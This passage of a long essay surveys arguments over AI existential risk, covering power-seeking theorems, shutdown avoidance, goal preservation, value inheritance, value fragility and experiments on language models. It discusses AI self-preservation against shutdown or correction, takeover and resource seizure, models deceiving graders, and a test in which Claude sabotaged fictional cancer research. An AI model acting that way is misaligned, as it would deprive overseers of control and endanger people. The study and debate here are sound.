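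Perhaps a machine could be very intelligent without having any goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a superintelligence couldn't play chess, manage your finances and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of them. MIRI replies that solving long problems and pursuing a goal are essentially the same thing. In a complicated world every long plan meets obstacles, and a system that still finishes the job must keep adjusting its actions until it succeeds. Companies are trying to build such systems because customers will pay for them.

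I see no flaw in that reply when it is applied to an AI agent that runs a project for months, but it is weaker for a system that answers a question and stops. Persistence within a task also differs from a permanent ambition for the world. For example, a good builder will work around many obstacles to finish your kitchen, but will stop when the job is done.

### Two doors

Suppose a machine must choose between two doors. The first leads to shutdown, and the second leads to a room from which the machine can reach any of three other outcomes. We know nothing about its goal, so we assign the four outcomes random values. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies behind the second door three times in four. The machine has no aversion to shutdown and chooses it when shutdown is the best outcome, which is one time in four. With 99 outcomes behind the second door, it would choose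 shutdown only one time in a hundred.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this intuition into a theorem. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a numerical reward, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects the most reward possible.

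The proof counts goals and does not assume they are drawn at random. It starts with any reward function and considers all the others that result from shuffling its numbers among the states. For example, if shutdown is worth 10 and the other three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1, the machine chooses shutdown. But the four numbers can be arranged in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 10 belongs to one of the three outcomes behind the second door.

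Turner and colleagues proved a general version for machines that maximize their average reward over the long run. Avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least as many arrangements of rewards as shutting down is, and under more if there are at least two other states where the machine could stay for good. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but varying the scoring. When moving left means death, another direction is better under most ways of scoring the game, because a living player can still reach thousands of different endings.

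They also define the power of a state mathematically, as roughly how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose we pick each outcome's value uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then worth 0.5 on average, while the best of the three outcomes in the other room averages 0.75, so the room gives the machine more power than shutdown does.

The theorem applies only to an optimal agent in a finite environment that the agent can fully observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks they cannot observe all the relevant facts. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they say they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power.

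The more powerful position is not always the better choice, either. In one of their examples, an agent can reach three outcomes by a longer route, or only two of them by a more direct one. The longer route provides more power, but it is best only when the agent prefers the extra outcome, which happens one time in three.

### What follows from random goals

Gallow also assumes random goals, but reaches a much less alarming conclusion. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires we know nothing about, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, or a series of choices, Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

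The last of these is what the example of the two doors showed, so that part of the argument holds. But Gallow finds no general bias towards gathering resources, developing technology or self-improvement. One reason is that he lets Sia care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. A machine that values calculating the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to conquer the world, even if doing so would let it calculate more digits later.

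He also stresses that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. In one of his examples, Sia has three possible acts and chooses the one that leaves least to chance about 38% of the time and the one that leaves most to chance about 29% of the time, which is a real bias but weak grounds for predicting catastrophe.

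Gallow also argues that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him get what he wants, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Some people reply that getting resources would have far fewer drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something you don't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of Sia's desires. He is right about drawbacks, but a more capable machine also fails less often, whatever it wants, and this removes one of the reasons ordinary people don't try to get rich.

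His oddest example is Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Because playing leads to more possible choices, a Sia with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. So a bias towards having more choices isn't the same as a bias towards survival.

The example works only because Gallow assigns the machine's desires at random, which makes dying in the third round as likely to attract it as any other outcome. Hardly anyone would build a machine like that. A machine with work to do would lose something by dying, so it would take the safe option.

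The machine's bias against leaving things to chance may have greater consequences for humans. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a superintelligence would prefer plans that are quick, that it controls directly, and that depend on few decisions by other agents. Gallow doubts that this leads to extermination, because the outcome of an attack on humanity would depend on how people responded, so attacking might leave more to chance than not attacking. Whether Gallow is right depends on how easily the machine could win.

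### Goals that come from training

Developers don't pick goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Gallow sets aside the similar worry that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary.

This weakens both his argument and theirs. In the example of the two doors, shutdown is the best outcome for one random goal in four, but almost never for a goal that a customer would pay for, such as finishing a program or running a warehouse. Training a machine to do useful work could therefore give it more reason to stay on than a random goal would. But developers can also train it to stay within its permissions, accept correction and stop when told, which random goals would hardly ever include.

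The dispute therefore depends on what training produces. MIRI expects it to produce proxies, meaning goals that are correlated with the intended one during training but not later. Its main example is evolution, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants and so gave us a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led people to nourishing food until they invented junk food. MIRI accepts that machine learning is much less random than natural selection, but thinks both find simple solutions first and then build on them.

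*Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?*, an essay on the blog *Cold Takes*, argues that people can train an AI to deceive them without meaning to. The people who score its answers are sometimes mistaken or misinformed, so they mark down some accurate answers and reward some deceptive ones. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* adds that an AI capable of new science would do the equivalent of years of human work, with many opportunities for irreversible mistakes. It argues that the abilities such work requires, combined with the imprecision of training on behaviour, are reason to expect dangerous goals.

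These are good reasons to expect trained goals to be imperfect, but we can't infer from them how imperfect the goals will be. A model that learned to please its graders might flatter its users and never seek control over anything. The comparison with evolution is also loose, because developers watch their systems and retrain them when they notice bad behaviour, and nobody supervised evolution in that way. MIRI replies that retraining changes how a system behaves without deeply changing what it is trying to do.

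MIRI also argues that most possible goals would be very bad for us, and compares them to lottery tickets, nearly all of which lose. That comparison again relies on a random draw. We can work out our chances from the number of losing tickets only if we know how someone picks the ticket.

Other critics think the idea is too vague. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Suppose a robot has a 99.9% chance of fetching the coffee and could raise it to 99.99% by seizing the power grid. If anything that raises the chance of success promotes the goal, the robot has some reason to seize the grid, but that reason may be tiny compared with the trouble of doing so. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further. Arepo, who admits to not being an expert,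 suspects that nobody can repair the definition and doubts that the idea ever made meaningful predictions about the real world. That criticism is too harsh on the narrow claim about shutdown, which is precise enough to prove in a model and test in experiments, but it is fairer when applied to broad claims that AI will "seek power".

### From seeking power to harming people

A machine could seek power and still leave people alone. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from other agents. An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares addresses part of this question. In it, highly capable agents nearly always try to take resources from regions they don't care about, provided that the resources are worth more than those used to extract them (Bensinger 2015, *From the MIRI Blog*).

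MIRI describes three ways a superintelligence that sought power could kill us. Humans need air, water, food and sunlight, and the machine could use the same matter and energy for something else. Humans are also potential rivals, if only because we could build a second superintelligence with different goals. Even a machine that didn't treat us as a threat might build so much machinery that the waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively soon.

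Cappelen and colleagues doubt that an AI's desire for power would lead to human extinction. Nation-states seek power but don't destroy every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about people in other countries. An AI might likewise want some power, but not enough to wipe us out.

Another argument is that even a much stronger party gains from trade, which economists call the law of comparative advantage. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one. After people invented the car, for example, they stopped trading with horses and turned the surplus ones into glue. The survival of the rest depended on how much people cared about them.

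The example of horses is a good answer to the argument from trade, but it also supports Cappelen and colleagues. Horses still exist because some people like them. A machine that cared about humans even a little might spare us if that took almost no effort, though we could be spared without being in charge. The model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares also gives some reason for hope, since people can make their resources harder to take by defending them. But a machine far more powerful than us could presumably reduce that difficulty.

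### Whether it would think better of its goal

Müller and Cannon object that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, the broad kind people have, but at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis, however, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the two premises use the word in different senses, they don't jointly support the argument's conclusion.

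Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. To become dangerous, it has to think beyond the board. It might realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of all this couldn't also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a small child can see that beating the child decisively isn't the point. They call it arbitrary to suppose that the machine can think beyond the game but can't question its goal.

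Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could think about all of these things without coming to agree with them. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go" for the Go program, it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

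Häggström then explains why the machine would probably keep its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

An AI that normally protects its goal would sometimes have reason to change it. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip maximizer adopted a new goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The maximizer would then rewrite its own goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

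*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote with a colleague, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it isn't a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. This may be right about what counts as irrational. But suppose a machine's goal is to make paperclips, and it chooses actions by predicting their results. It would still predict fewer paperclips if it dropped the goal, so it would choose to keep it.

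Häggström answers the charge of ambiguity, since both premises need only one kind of intelligence, the ability to reach goals in a wide range of situations. But he pictures a machine that consults a single clear goal for every decision, and he attributes people's greater flexibility to confusion about what they really want. A network trained on human writing and then on many kinds of feedback may be confused in much the same way, and reflection could then change its goals, for better or worse. He leaves open whether there are moral truths that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover and act on.

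### King Midas and the paperclip maximizer

In the stories that Pinker finds silliest, the machine does exactly what we asked, as in the tale of Midas. Someone tells an AI to make paperclips, and it turns all the matter it can reach, including people, into paperclips, because nobody told it to stop or to spare them. Pinker's other examples include an AI that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam, and one that makes people happy by putting them all on dopamine drips.

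He calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand a simple request. He argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals. He says a robot would respond to "Grab the waiter" by picking up the maître d' only in a television comedy like *Get Smart*.

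Pinker was right about understanding. Current language models usually work out what a loosely worded request means, and a superintelligence would presumably do it better. Even MIRI no longer relies on the comparison to a literal-minded genie. It distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal for an AI, from inner alignment, which is getting any particular goal into the AI. Midas had an outer alignment problem. MIRI thinks that inner alignment is the more fundamental problem, and that developers are too far from solving it to "make wishes" at all.

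A machine can know what we meant without caring about it. A con artist understands what the victim wants, and people who know why they evolved a taste for sugar still eat cake. MIRI argues that an AI could similarly give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values. The disaster MIRI fears could happen even if the AI understood us and meant us no harm.

Pinker's own principle that being smart is not the same as wanting something supports this reply, because it implies that a machine can understand a request without wanting to fulfil it. His remark about conflicting goals has a similar problem, because an agent can balance two goals only if it has both. A paperclip maximizer can know that people want to live without sharing that goal, and it can use this knowledge to predict what they will do when it tries to take their iron.

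Understanding what people want does make the developers' job easier, though. They don't have to write a formula that covers everything people value, as many researchers once feared they would. They can train a model to do what its users mean, using what it has already learned about human intentions from text. This understanding would also help a model work out what its graders want to see.

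## Whether machines will inherit human values

Understanding people would not make a machine care about them, but it might come to care for another reason. Value inheritance, the idea that machines will adopt our values, has very different versions. Some people see machines as our descendants and think a world run by them would still be ours. Others expect any sufficiently wise mind to work out what is right, whoever built it. A third group expects machines that grow up among people to learn to care about them, as children do.

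### Machines as heirs

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected robots to develop in four generations of about a decade each. The first would have the computing power of a reptile's brain, and the last, in the 2030s, that of a human brain. He wrote that humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor". When a *Wired* interviewer suggested in 1995 that such machines might bring about our demise, Moravec answered that he didn't consider it a demise. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" (quoted in Elon University's database of predictions) and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults.

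Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, answered the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) with "Yes, but they will be our children." He saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". But most of his article is about how people could live longer. He expected them to replace worn-out organs, and then the brain piece by piece, until they were machines themselves. People already living would then be among those who inherit the Earth, which makes the prospect much easier to welcome.

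The economist Robin Hanson turned this attitude into an argument in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of you shape your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. For billions of years these were mostly in DNA, but he thinks that in humans they have been mostly in culture for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value friendship, art, law and liberty, which he expects them to tend to pass on to the AIs they build. He concludes that AIs are literally our descendants, and argues that natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even strange ones. He compares fearing AI to banning people from leaving Earth in case those who settle in space one day kill those who stayed.

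Hanson can define descent by culture, but then a machine is our descendant only if it values friendship and liberty, and those who warn of AI risk doubt that it will. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have none of these "genes", even though humans made it. Yudkowsky, in *Value is Fragile* (2009), partly agrees with Hanson. He would be happy with a galactic civilization of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share, and says that this is what we get "if things go right", but he doesn't expect it to happen by default.

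Natural selection is also a poor guide to what we should want. It favours leaving as many surviving offspring as possible, but people who use contraception don't usually think they are making a mistake.

An heir also can't satisfy the interests of people who are still alive. Moravec's comparison is comforting because parents normally live out their lives without being killed by their children. If they were killed, the survival of the family would be little consolation. Hanson replies that we have no rivals yet, since the space settlers in his example don't exist, and he allows that taking sides might make sense once they do. His reply is reasonable for people who will be dead by then. In 2023 he thought AI was at least decades from being able to replace people in most job tasks. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, most of the people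 now making decisions about AI will have to live alongside the result.

Moravec relied on law and taxes rather than family feeling to protect living people. In his forecast, people on Earth enjoy a long retirement funded by taxes on robot companies. Only humans vote. The companies have laws built into their motives, including human rights and antitrust provisions, and law-abiding machines band together against outlaws. Away from Earth, machines redesign themselves without human voters, and he expected the built-in laws to matter less there. He thought most of these machines would stay decent, because immortals with long memories need good reputations. But he also thought an entity that fell behind its neighbours was "likely to be eaten", and that this might be the usual fate of humans who left Earth too late.

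### Whether a wiser mind would be a better one

The second version doesn't depend on kinship. *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of J. Storrs Hall's book *Beyond AI*, argues that people have become better mostly because they have become smarter. Our genes are essentially the same as those of our ancestors forty thousand years ago, who lived in tribes of a few hundred and were more or less constantly at war. Today we live fairly peacefully in societies that span a continent, so the improvement must be in our ideas.

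According to Hall, one of these ideas is that honesty pays in the long run. He cites World Bank figures from 2006 that put wealth in rich countries at about $439,000 a person. About $353,000 of this came from education, skills and institutions such as the rule of law, rather than from land or machinery. A machine could learn these lessons faster than we did. It need not have sexual jealousy or an instinct to defer to rank. If it expected to live forever, it also couldn't count on dying before anyone discovered its wrongdoing.

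Much of this is an argument that good behaviour is useful, and it is most useful to someone whom others can punish or avoid. Hall admits that AIs might differ in ability far more than people do, which could remove the pressure to return favours, and that companies and armies will probably build selfish or aggressive ones. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which intelligence might lead to kindness: a machine might find kindness useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each is either insufficient or unlikely unless developers deliberately design for it. Our own record is not encouraging either, since Hall mentions that the spread of *Homo sapiens* over the globe went together with the extermination of our nearest relatives.

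Aaronson has a different reason for hope. He argues that if intelligence and goals were independent in practice, we couldn't regard "education, knowledge, and enlightenment as instruments for moral betterment". *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* quotes this remark at the start. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites another of his points, that very few great scientists and intellectuals supported Nazi Germany. But those scientists were people, and presumably had ordinary human sympathies before their education. Education may improve someone who already cares about others but be unable to create that care.

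Philosophers have argued for centuries about a stronger claim, that a fully rational agent would also be moral. Immanuel Kant thought it would. David Hume thought that reason tells us how to get what we want but not what to want, so a perfectly rational agent could want anything. Müller points out that the argument for risk has to go against the Kantian tradition, and cites a 2010 paper on the singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers suggested that if Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might bring a morality explosion with it. He leaned towards Hume, but wasn't certain. He also saw a drawback in the Kantian view, because a mind able to correct its own values might reject the ones we gave it.

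Häggström writes that a machine could become good by reasoning alone only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination a "tall order". In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truth, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgement motivates by itself. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung, who reports these figures, thinks that people who hold the first view are less likely to hold the second, so the real share is probably lower.

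Dung argues that even if both views were true, they wouldn't protect us. A professor could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to act on them. Philosophers who think that moral judgement always motivates accept that such a person could exist, but they say the professor is only using moral words, without making genuine moral judgements. In the same way, a superintelligence could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and the theory would imply only that it hadn't been sincere.

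The philosopher Peter Railton has a stronger version of the idea, based on how minds develop. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may have a common root, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If so, a system that became generally intelligent would normally acquire some moral sensitivity, which would be hard to remove without damaging its other abilities. Dung replies that a system can be good at moral reasoning without being motivated to act on it. He also cites game-playing programs that become very good at collecting points in ways that defeat the purpose of the game, such as moving in circles forever. But he leaves open whether developers could train a system with much broader abilities to pursue any goal whatsoever, and the video game examples can't settle that.

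If a machine discovered the moral truth and acted on it, we might not survive. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the moral truth is that we should maximize pleasure. The machine would have strong reason to convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so we would all die. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and give up the other hundred billion galaxies. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) considers a Kantian machine, which would refuse to lie to us or kill us but might not care whether we flourished. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Huw Price and Vold nevertheless want machines to be ethically superhuman, but they ask whether such machines would end up policing our values.

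Häggström doubts that the tall order holds but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. He also describes a possibility between Hume's and Kant's, in which a machine that kept revising its goals might settle at one of a limited number of end points, depending on where it started. Its makers would then have to choose a starting point that led to a good end point, much like parents bringing up a child.

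### Raising a machine

Nicolas Berggruen, in *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-intelligent Child?*, compares developing AI to raising a child. He wants AIs to learn filial piety, the Confucian reverence for parents. Confucius taught that feeding your parents isn't enough, since people also feed their dogs and horses. Berggruen hopes that machines with a sense of attachment would turn to us for guidance and even love, rather than regard us as a "disposable nuisance".

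It is reasonable to think that machines could learn human values as children do. Hall writes that babies are born without their parents' morals, ready to lie, cheat and steal, and that people are still learning to take account of others' feelings at the age of twenty. They become decent because adults teach and correct them for years. Developers also teach and correct machines, and they control the lessons far more closely than any parent can. Hall suggests that developers could start a machine off nice and let it learn selfishness only if it had to.

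But children already want affection and fear rejection, so parents can use these responses without having to create them. A python raised as lovingly as a child would not acquire human values, and some people raised in ordinary homes still become psychopaths. Hall thinks a conscience combines innate moral capacities with the ethics of a culture, and that an AI without one would be "a superhuman psychopath". Upbringing can therefore work only if the machine is already disposed to respond to it in the right way.

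Parents can also correct a child while it is weaker than they are, and it grows up to be only about as strong as they are. Someone who only pretends to be good until the age of eighteen still has neighbours, employers and police to keep their behaviour in check. A superintelligence might not face any comparable check.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, warns against exaggerating the contrast with humans. Soares expects the first AI minds to be made of badly connected parts, and their eventual goals to depend on how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith remarks that this sounds like people. Humans share bodies, genes and ways of learning that machines lack, but nobody has shown which of these a mind needs to develop good values. So these differences mean we can't assume that upbringing would give a machine human values, but it still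 might.

### Cruelty and conquest

A machine that faithfully inherited human values might still be dangerous, because those values include much that we would rather not pass on. Berggruen concedes that AIs will reflect our hates and prejudices along with our loves. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, collected under *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one reader says that evolution also gave us our hostility to outsiders, and that people are most motivated when they have someone to fear and hate. Hall describes our deference to rank, which made slavery a stable institution for many centuries. The same deference led ordinary people in Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments to do what they thought was torture because a scientist told them to.

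A defender of value inheritance can answer that we also have standards, which Yudkowsky calls "metamorals", by which we condemn this cruelty. A machine that inherited these standards along with our values might continue our moral progress. This is a fair answer, but the standards and the cruelty have coexisted throughout recorded history. Which prevailed has often depended on whether the victims could fight back, and humans might not be able to fight back against a superintelligence.

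### How exact the copy would have to be

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a nearly perfect copy of our values could still be a disaster. A mind that had almost all of them but never got bored might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of friendship, but not actual friends, might live in a permanent illusion. One that valued discoveries but not conscious experience might fill the universe with achievements that nobody was there to enjoy. Yudkowsky claims that several different omissions would be this bad, not that every omission would be.

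In the general reasoning Carlsmith describes, a slightly wrong measure of value agrees well with the right one in familiar situations. But a superintelligence would search an enormous range of unfamiliar situations for whatever scores highest on the wrong measure, and there the two measures may barely agree.

How much a missing value matters depends on how values combine. Suppose a good future needs ten things, each present to a degree between 0 and 1, and a machine pursues only nine of them. If the tenth uses up resources, the machine will provide none of it. If the worth of the future is the sum of the ten, we could still get nine out of ten. If it is the product, the future is worth nothing. Yudkowsky's examples are strongest where a value works like a factor in a product, as consciousness plausibly does.

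Giving a machine an extra goal foreign to us may do less harm than leaving out something we value. *On the fragility of values* argues that our values are fragile when someone first tries to define them, but reasonably robust once fully spelled out. Suppose a machine pursues everything we value plus a foreign goal that can never add more than one point to its total score. Then it will never sacrifice more than one point of what we value for that goal. If one point is a small loss, the future is still good.

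Taken to its limit, the argument that human values are fragile would also give us reason to fear one another. Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with living happily in a simulation. Utilitarians who want to maximize happiness agree with those who want only to minimize suffering about most everyday questions, yet the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a route through the city and then end up on opposite sides of the map. By this standard, most people are paperclip maximizers to each other. Reading a book or falling in love might even change your values enough to make you one by the standards of your former self.

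Carlsmith rejects that conclusion and thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than a paperclip maximizer would. If he is right, values can differ somewhat without catastrophe, at least between minds as similar as ours. The worst outcomes also require a single agent that pursues its goal to the limit and that nobody can stop. The fragility claim is also mainly about how good the future would be. A machine could leave us a comfortable planet and fill the rest of the galaxy with something we find pointless, which Yudkowsky would consider a great loss even though it wouldn't kill everyone on Earth.

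### Peace without shared values

Hanson read the posts on which Yudkowsky based his conclusion and still disagreed. He also argues separately that we worry too much about what machines will value. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks the reader to imagine having to move to another country. You would want one that had a use for your skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. You wouldn't choose it by its people's answers to the World Values Survey. Once machines far surpass us, he thinks, we will be like retirees choosing a country. We will have little to sell, so we will mainly need the machines to respect our property.

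Shared values can make conflict worse. Hanson's example in *Seek Peace, Not Values* is property with a sea view. If your rich neighbours want the same view, they may outbid you, but if they prefer mountains, you can all have what you want.

Hanson expects machines to obey the law because they will need it themselves. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he proposes strong enforcement of contracts for retirement and inheritance. If machines used the same contract law with each other as with us, cheating human pensioners would make all the machines' other contracts less secure. He finds this more workable than Chalmers's ideal of proving that AI systems and all their successors will stay benign, though he grants that it could fail. The legal scholar Peter Salib similarly argues in episode *44* of the podcast AXRP (2025) that AIs with the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people would be less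 likely to attack us.

Hall also relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even the stronger party gains from trade. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. Joe spends an eight-hour day making eight doohickeys and swaps them for twelve of your widgets. The trade saves you half an hour and saves Joe four. But your gain shrinks as your advantage grows. If you were a hundred times as productive, you could make those eight doohickeys yourself in 72 seconds, so Joe's whole day of work couldn't save you more than that, and the land under his house might be worth much more to you than his work.

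The law could also change in ways that would be fatal to us. One reader of Hanson's reply to Chalmers imagined a hundred trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would subsidize air for everyone then alive and charge anyone born later the market price, all without breaking a contract. Contract law can also survive when the strong exclude the weak from it. American courts enforced contracts between settlers for generations while the government broke its treaties with Native American nations.

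Law is still worth having as a second line of defence, particularly if there are many machines of similar strength. But it doesn't avoid the problem of values, because something has to make the machines want to keep the law. A reader of *Prefer Law to Values* observed that if developers could reliably do that, they could presumably give machines other values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* adds that a machine that wanted our good would be far better for us than one that only traded with us. It contrasts the gains from trading with the world economy with those from having an economy that wanted above all to please you.

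### From human values to safety

Stalin, whom Carlsmith mentions as someone we wouldn't want to steer the future, had human values in any sense that descent or upbringing could guarantee. He had human parents and a human brain, and he studied at a seminary. So we can't infer from "it has human values" that we need not fear it. Human values aren't strictly necessary either, because a machine with very strange tastes would be harmless if it reliably left us alone. To get from human values to safety, we need at least these further premises:

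1. The machine takes over the values we would defend on reflection, such as kindness and fairness, and not the whole human range.
2. It acts on those values when they conflict with its other aims, and doesn't merely describe them well.
3. They protect the people alive now, as well as humanity's heirs or conscious life in general.
4. They survive great power, unfamiliar situations and the machine's redesign of itself and its successors.
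5. Its remaining errors are either minor or ones that somebody can still correct.
6. All of this is true of every machine powerful enough to do irreparable harm.

The fourth premise is the hardest to check in advance, because nobody can observe how a system uses great power until it has that power. The first two are easier to test, since researchers can already compare the values that AI models express with how the models behave.

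## What AI models have learned of human values

A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and people then correct it for months, which is the closest any machine has come to being raised by people. Experiments on these models can therefore show something about which of our values a machine picks up this way and how firmly it keeps them.

### Many voices, one character

To predict the next word of a sermon, a ransom note or a doctor's letter, a model has to infer what kind of person is writing and what that person would say. Pretraining therefore teaches it to imitate many characters, both good and bad, which researchers call personas. Later training selects one of them, usually a helpful and polite assistant.

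Pretraining also teaches a model a great deal about human values. This knowledge doesn't ensure good behavior, since a con artist has it too. How the model acts depends largely on which character it is playing.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scene in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the scene was called Claude, and considerably more often when it had another name. They think the model took the scene for the start of a dramatic story. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation it fell back on what it had read about AIs, much of it science fiction.

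### Alignment by default

Some people think that training of this kind might solve most of the alignment problem without any special effort. *Alignment By Default* (2020), by the researcher John Wentworth, describes how this could happen. Some concepts, such as "tree", summarize so much about the world that very different learners would arrive at them. If human values are such a concept, a model that learns only to predict text will form it too. Developers would then need only enough examples to direct the model to a concept it already has.

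Wentworth also saw how this could go wrong. A capable model would have learned both "what is good" and "what the graders will approve of", and the second fits the examples slightly better because they come from people who make mistakes.

In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope were more confident. They pointed out that parents can't see inside a child's brain, yet most children turn out fairly decent, thanks partly to a crude system of innate rewards. Developers, by contrast, can read every number in a network, adjust all of them after each mistake, and test the result in as many invented situations as they like. Belrose and Pope also expected a model to learn ordinary moral judgements early, because these are simple and appear throughout its training text, and so to have decent values before it was clever enough to scheme against its trainers.

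People who worry about AI risk reply that imitating people doesn't make a system like them, just as an actor can play a drunk without being drunk. Yudkowsky also argued in 2023 that predicting text can take abilities that writing it doesn't. A person can publish a list of scrambled passwords, each followed by the original, just by copying it out, but a program would have to break the scrambling to predict the list perfectly. Training therefore pushes a model towards abilities that the writers didn't have, and nobody knows what else it pushes the model towards. On this view, the friendly assistant is a role, and the system playing it could have quite different aims.

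Imitating human values doesn't guarantee that a model holds them. But this doesn't show that the model has other aims behind the role it plays, and a model that kept to the role in every situation would serve us as well as a sincere one. How easily the model drops the role therefore matters more than whether it is sincere.

### Ten lives for one

One test of whether models have values is whether their preferences are consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them choose between them. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. If a model chose at random, its preferences would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes: it would choose the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. For the largest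 models, the rate was below 1%.

Preferences this consistent can be summarized in numbers. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ<sub>x</sub> and a spread σ<sub>x</sub>, and chose the values that best fitted the model's answers. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* is one unit better on average and both spreads are 1, the model picks *x* about 76% of the time.

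GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, although it might have denied such preferences if asked directly. Larger models were more opposed to any change in their own values but, more reassuringly, were also more opposed to gaining power by force.

The ten-to-one figure could come from a strong bias about countries, or from a mild bias in a model whose preferences depend little on the number of lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where U is utility and N is the number of lives. Every doubling of N adds the same amount of utility, 0.69a, so a ten-to-one rate requires a gap between two countries equal to only 3.3 doublings. If the model's preferences depend little on N, then *a* is small, and a mild bias can produce that gap.

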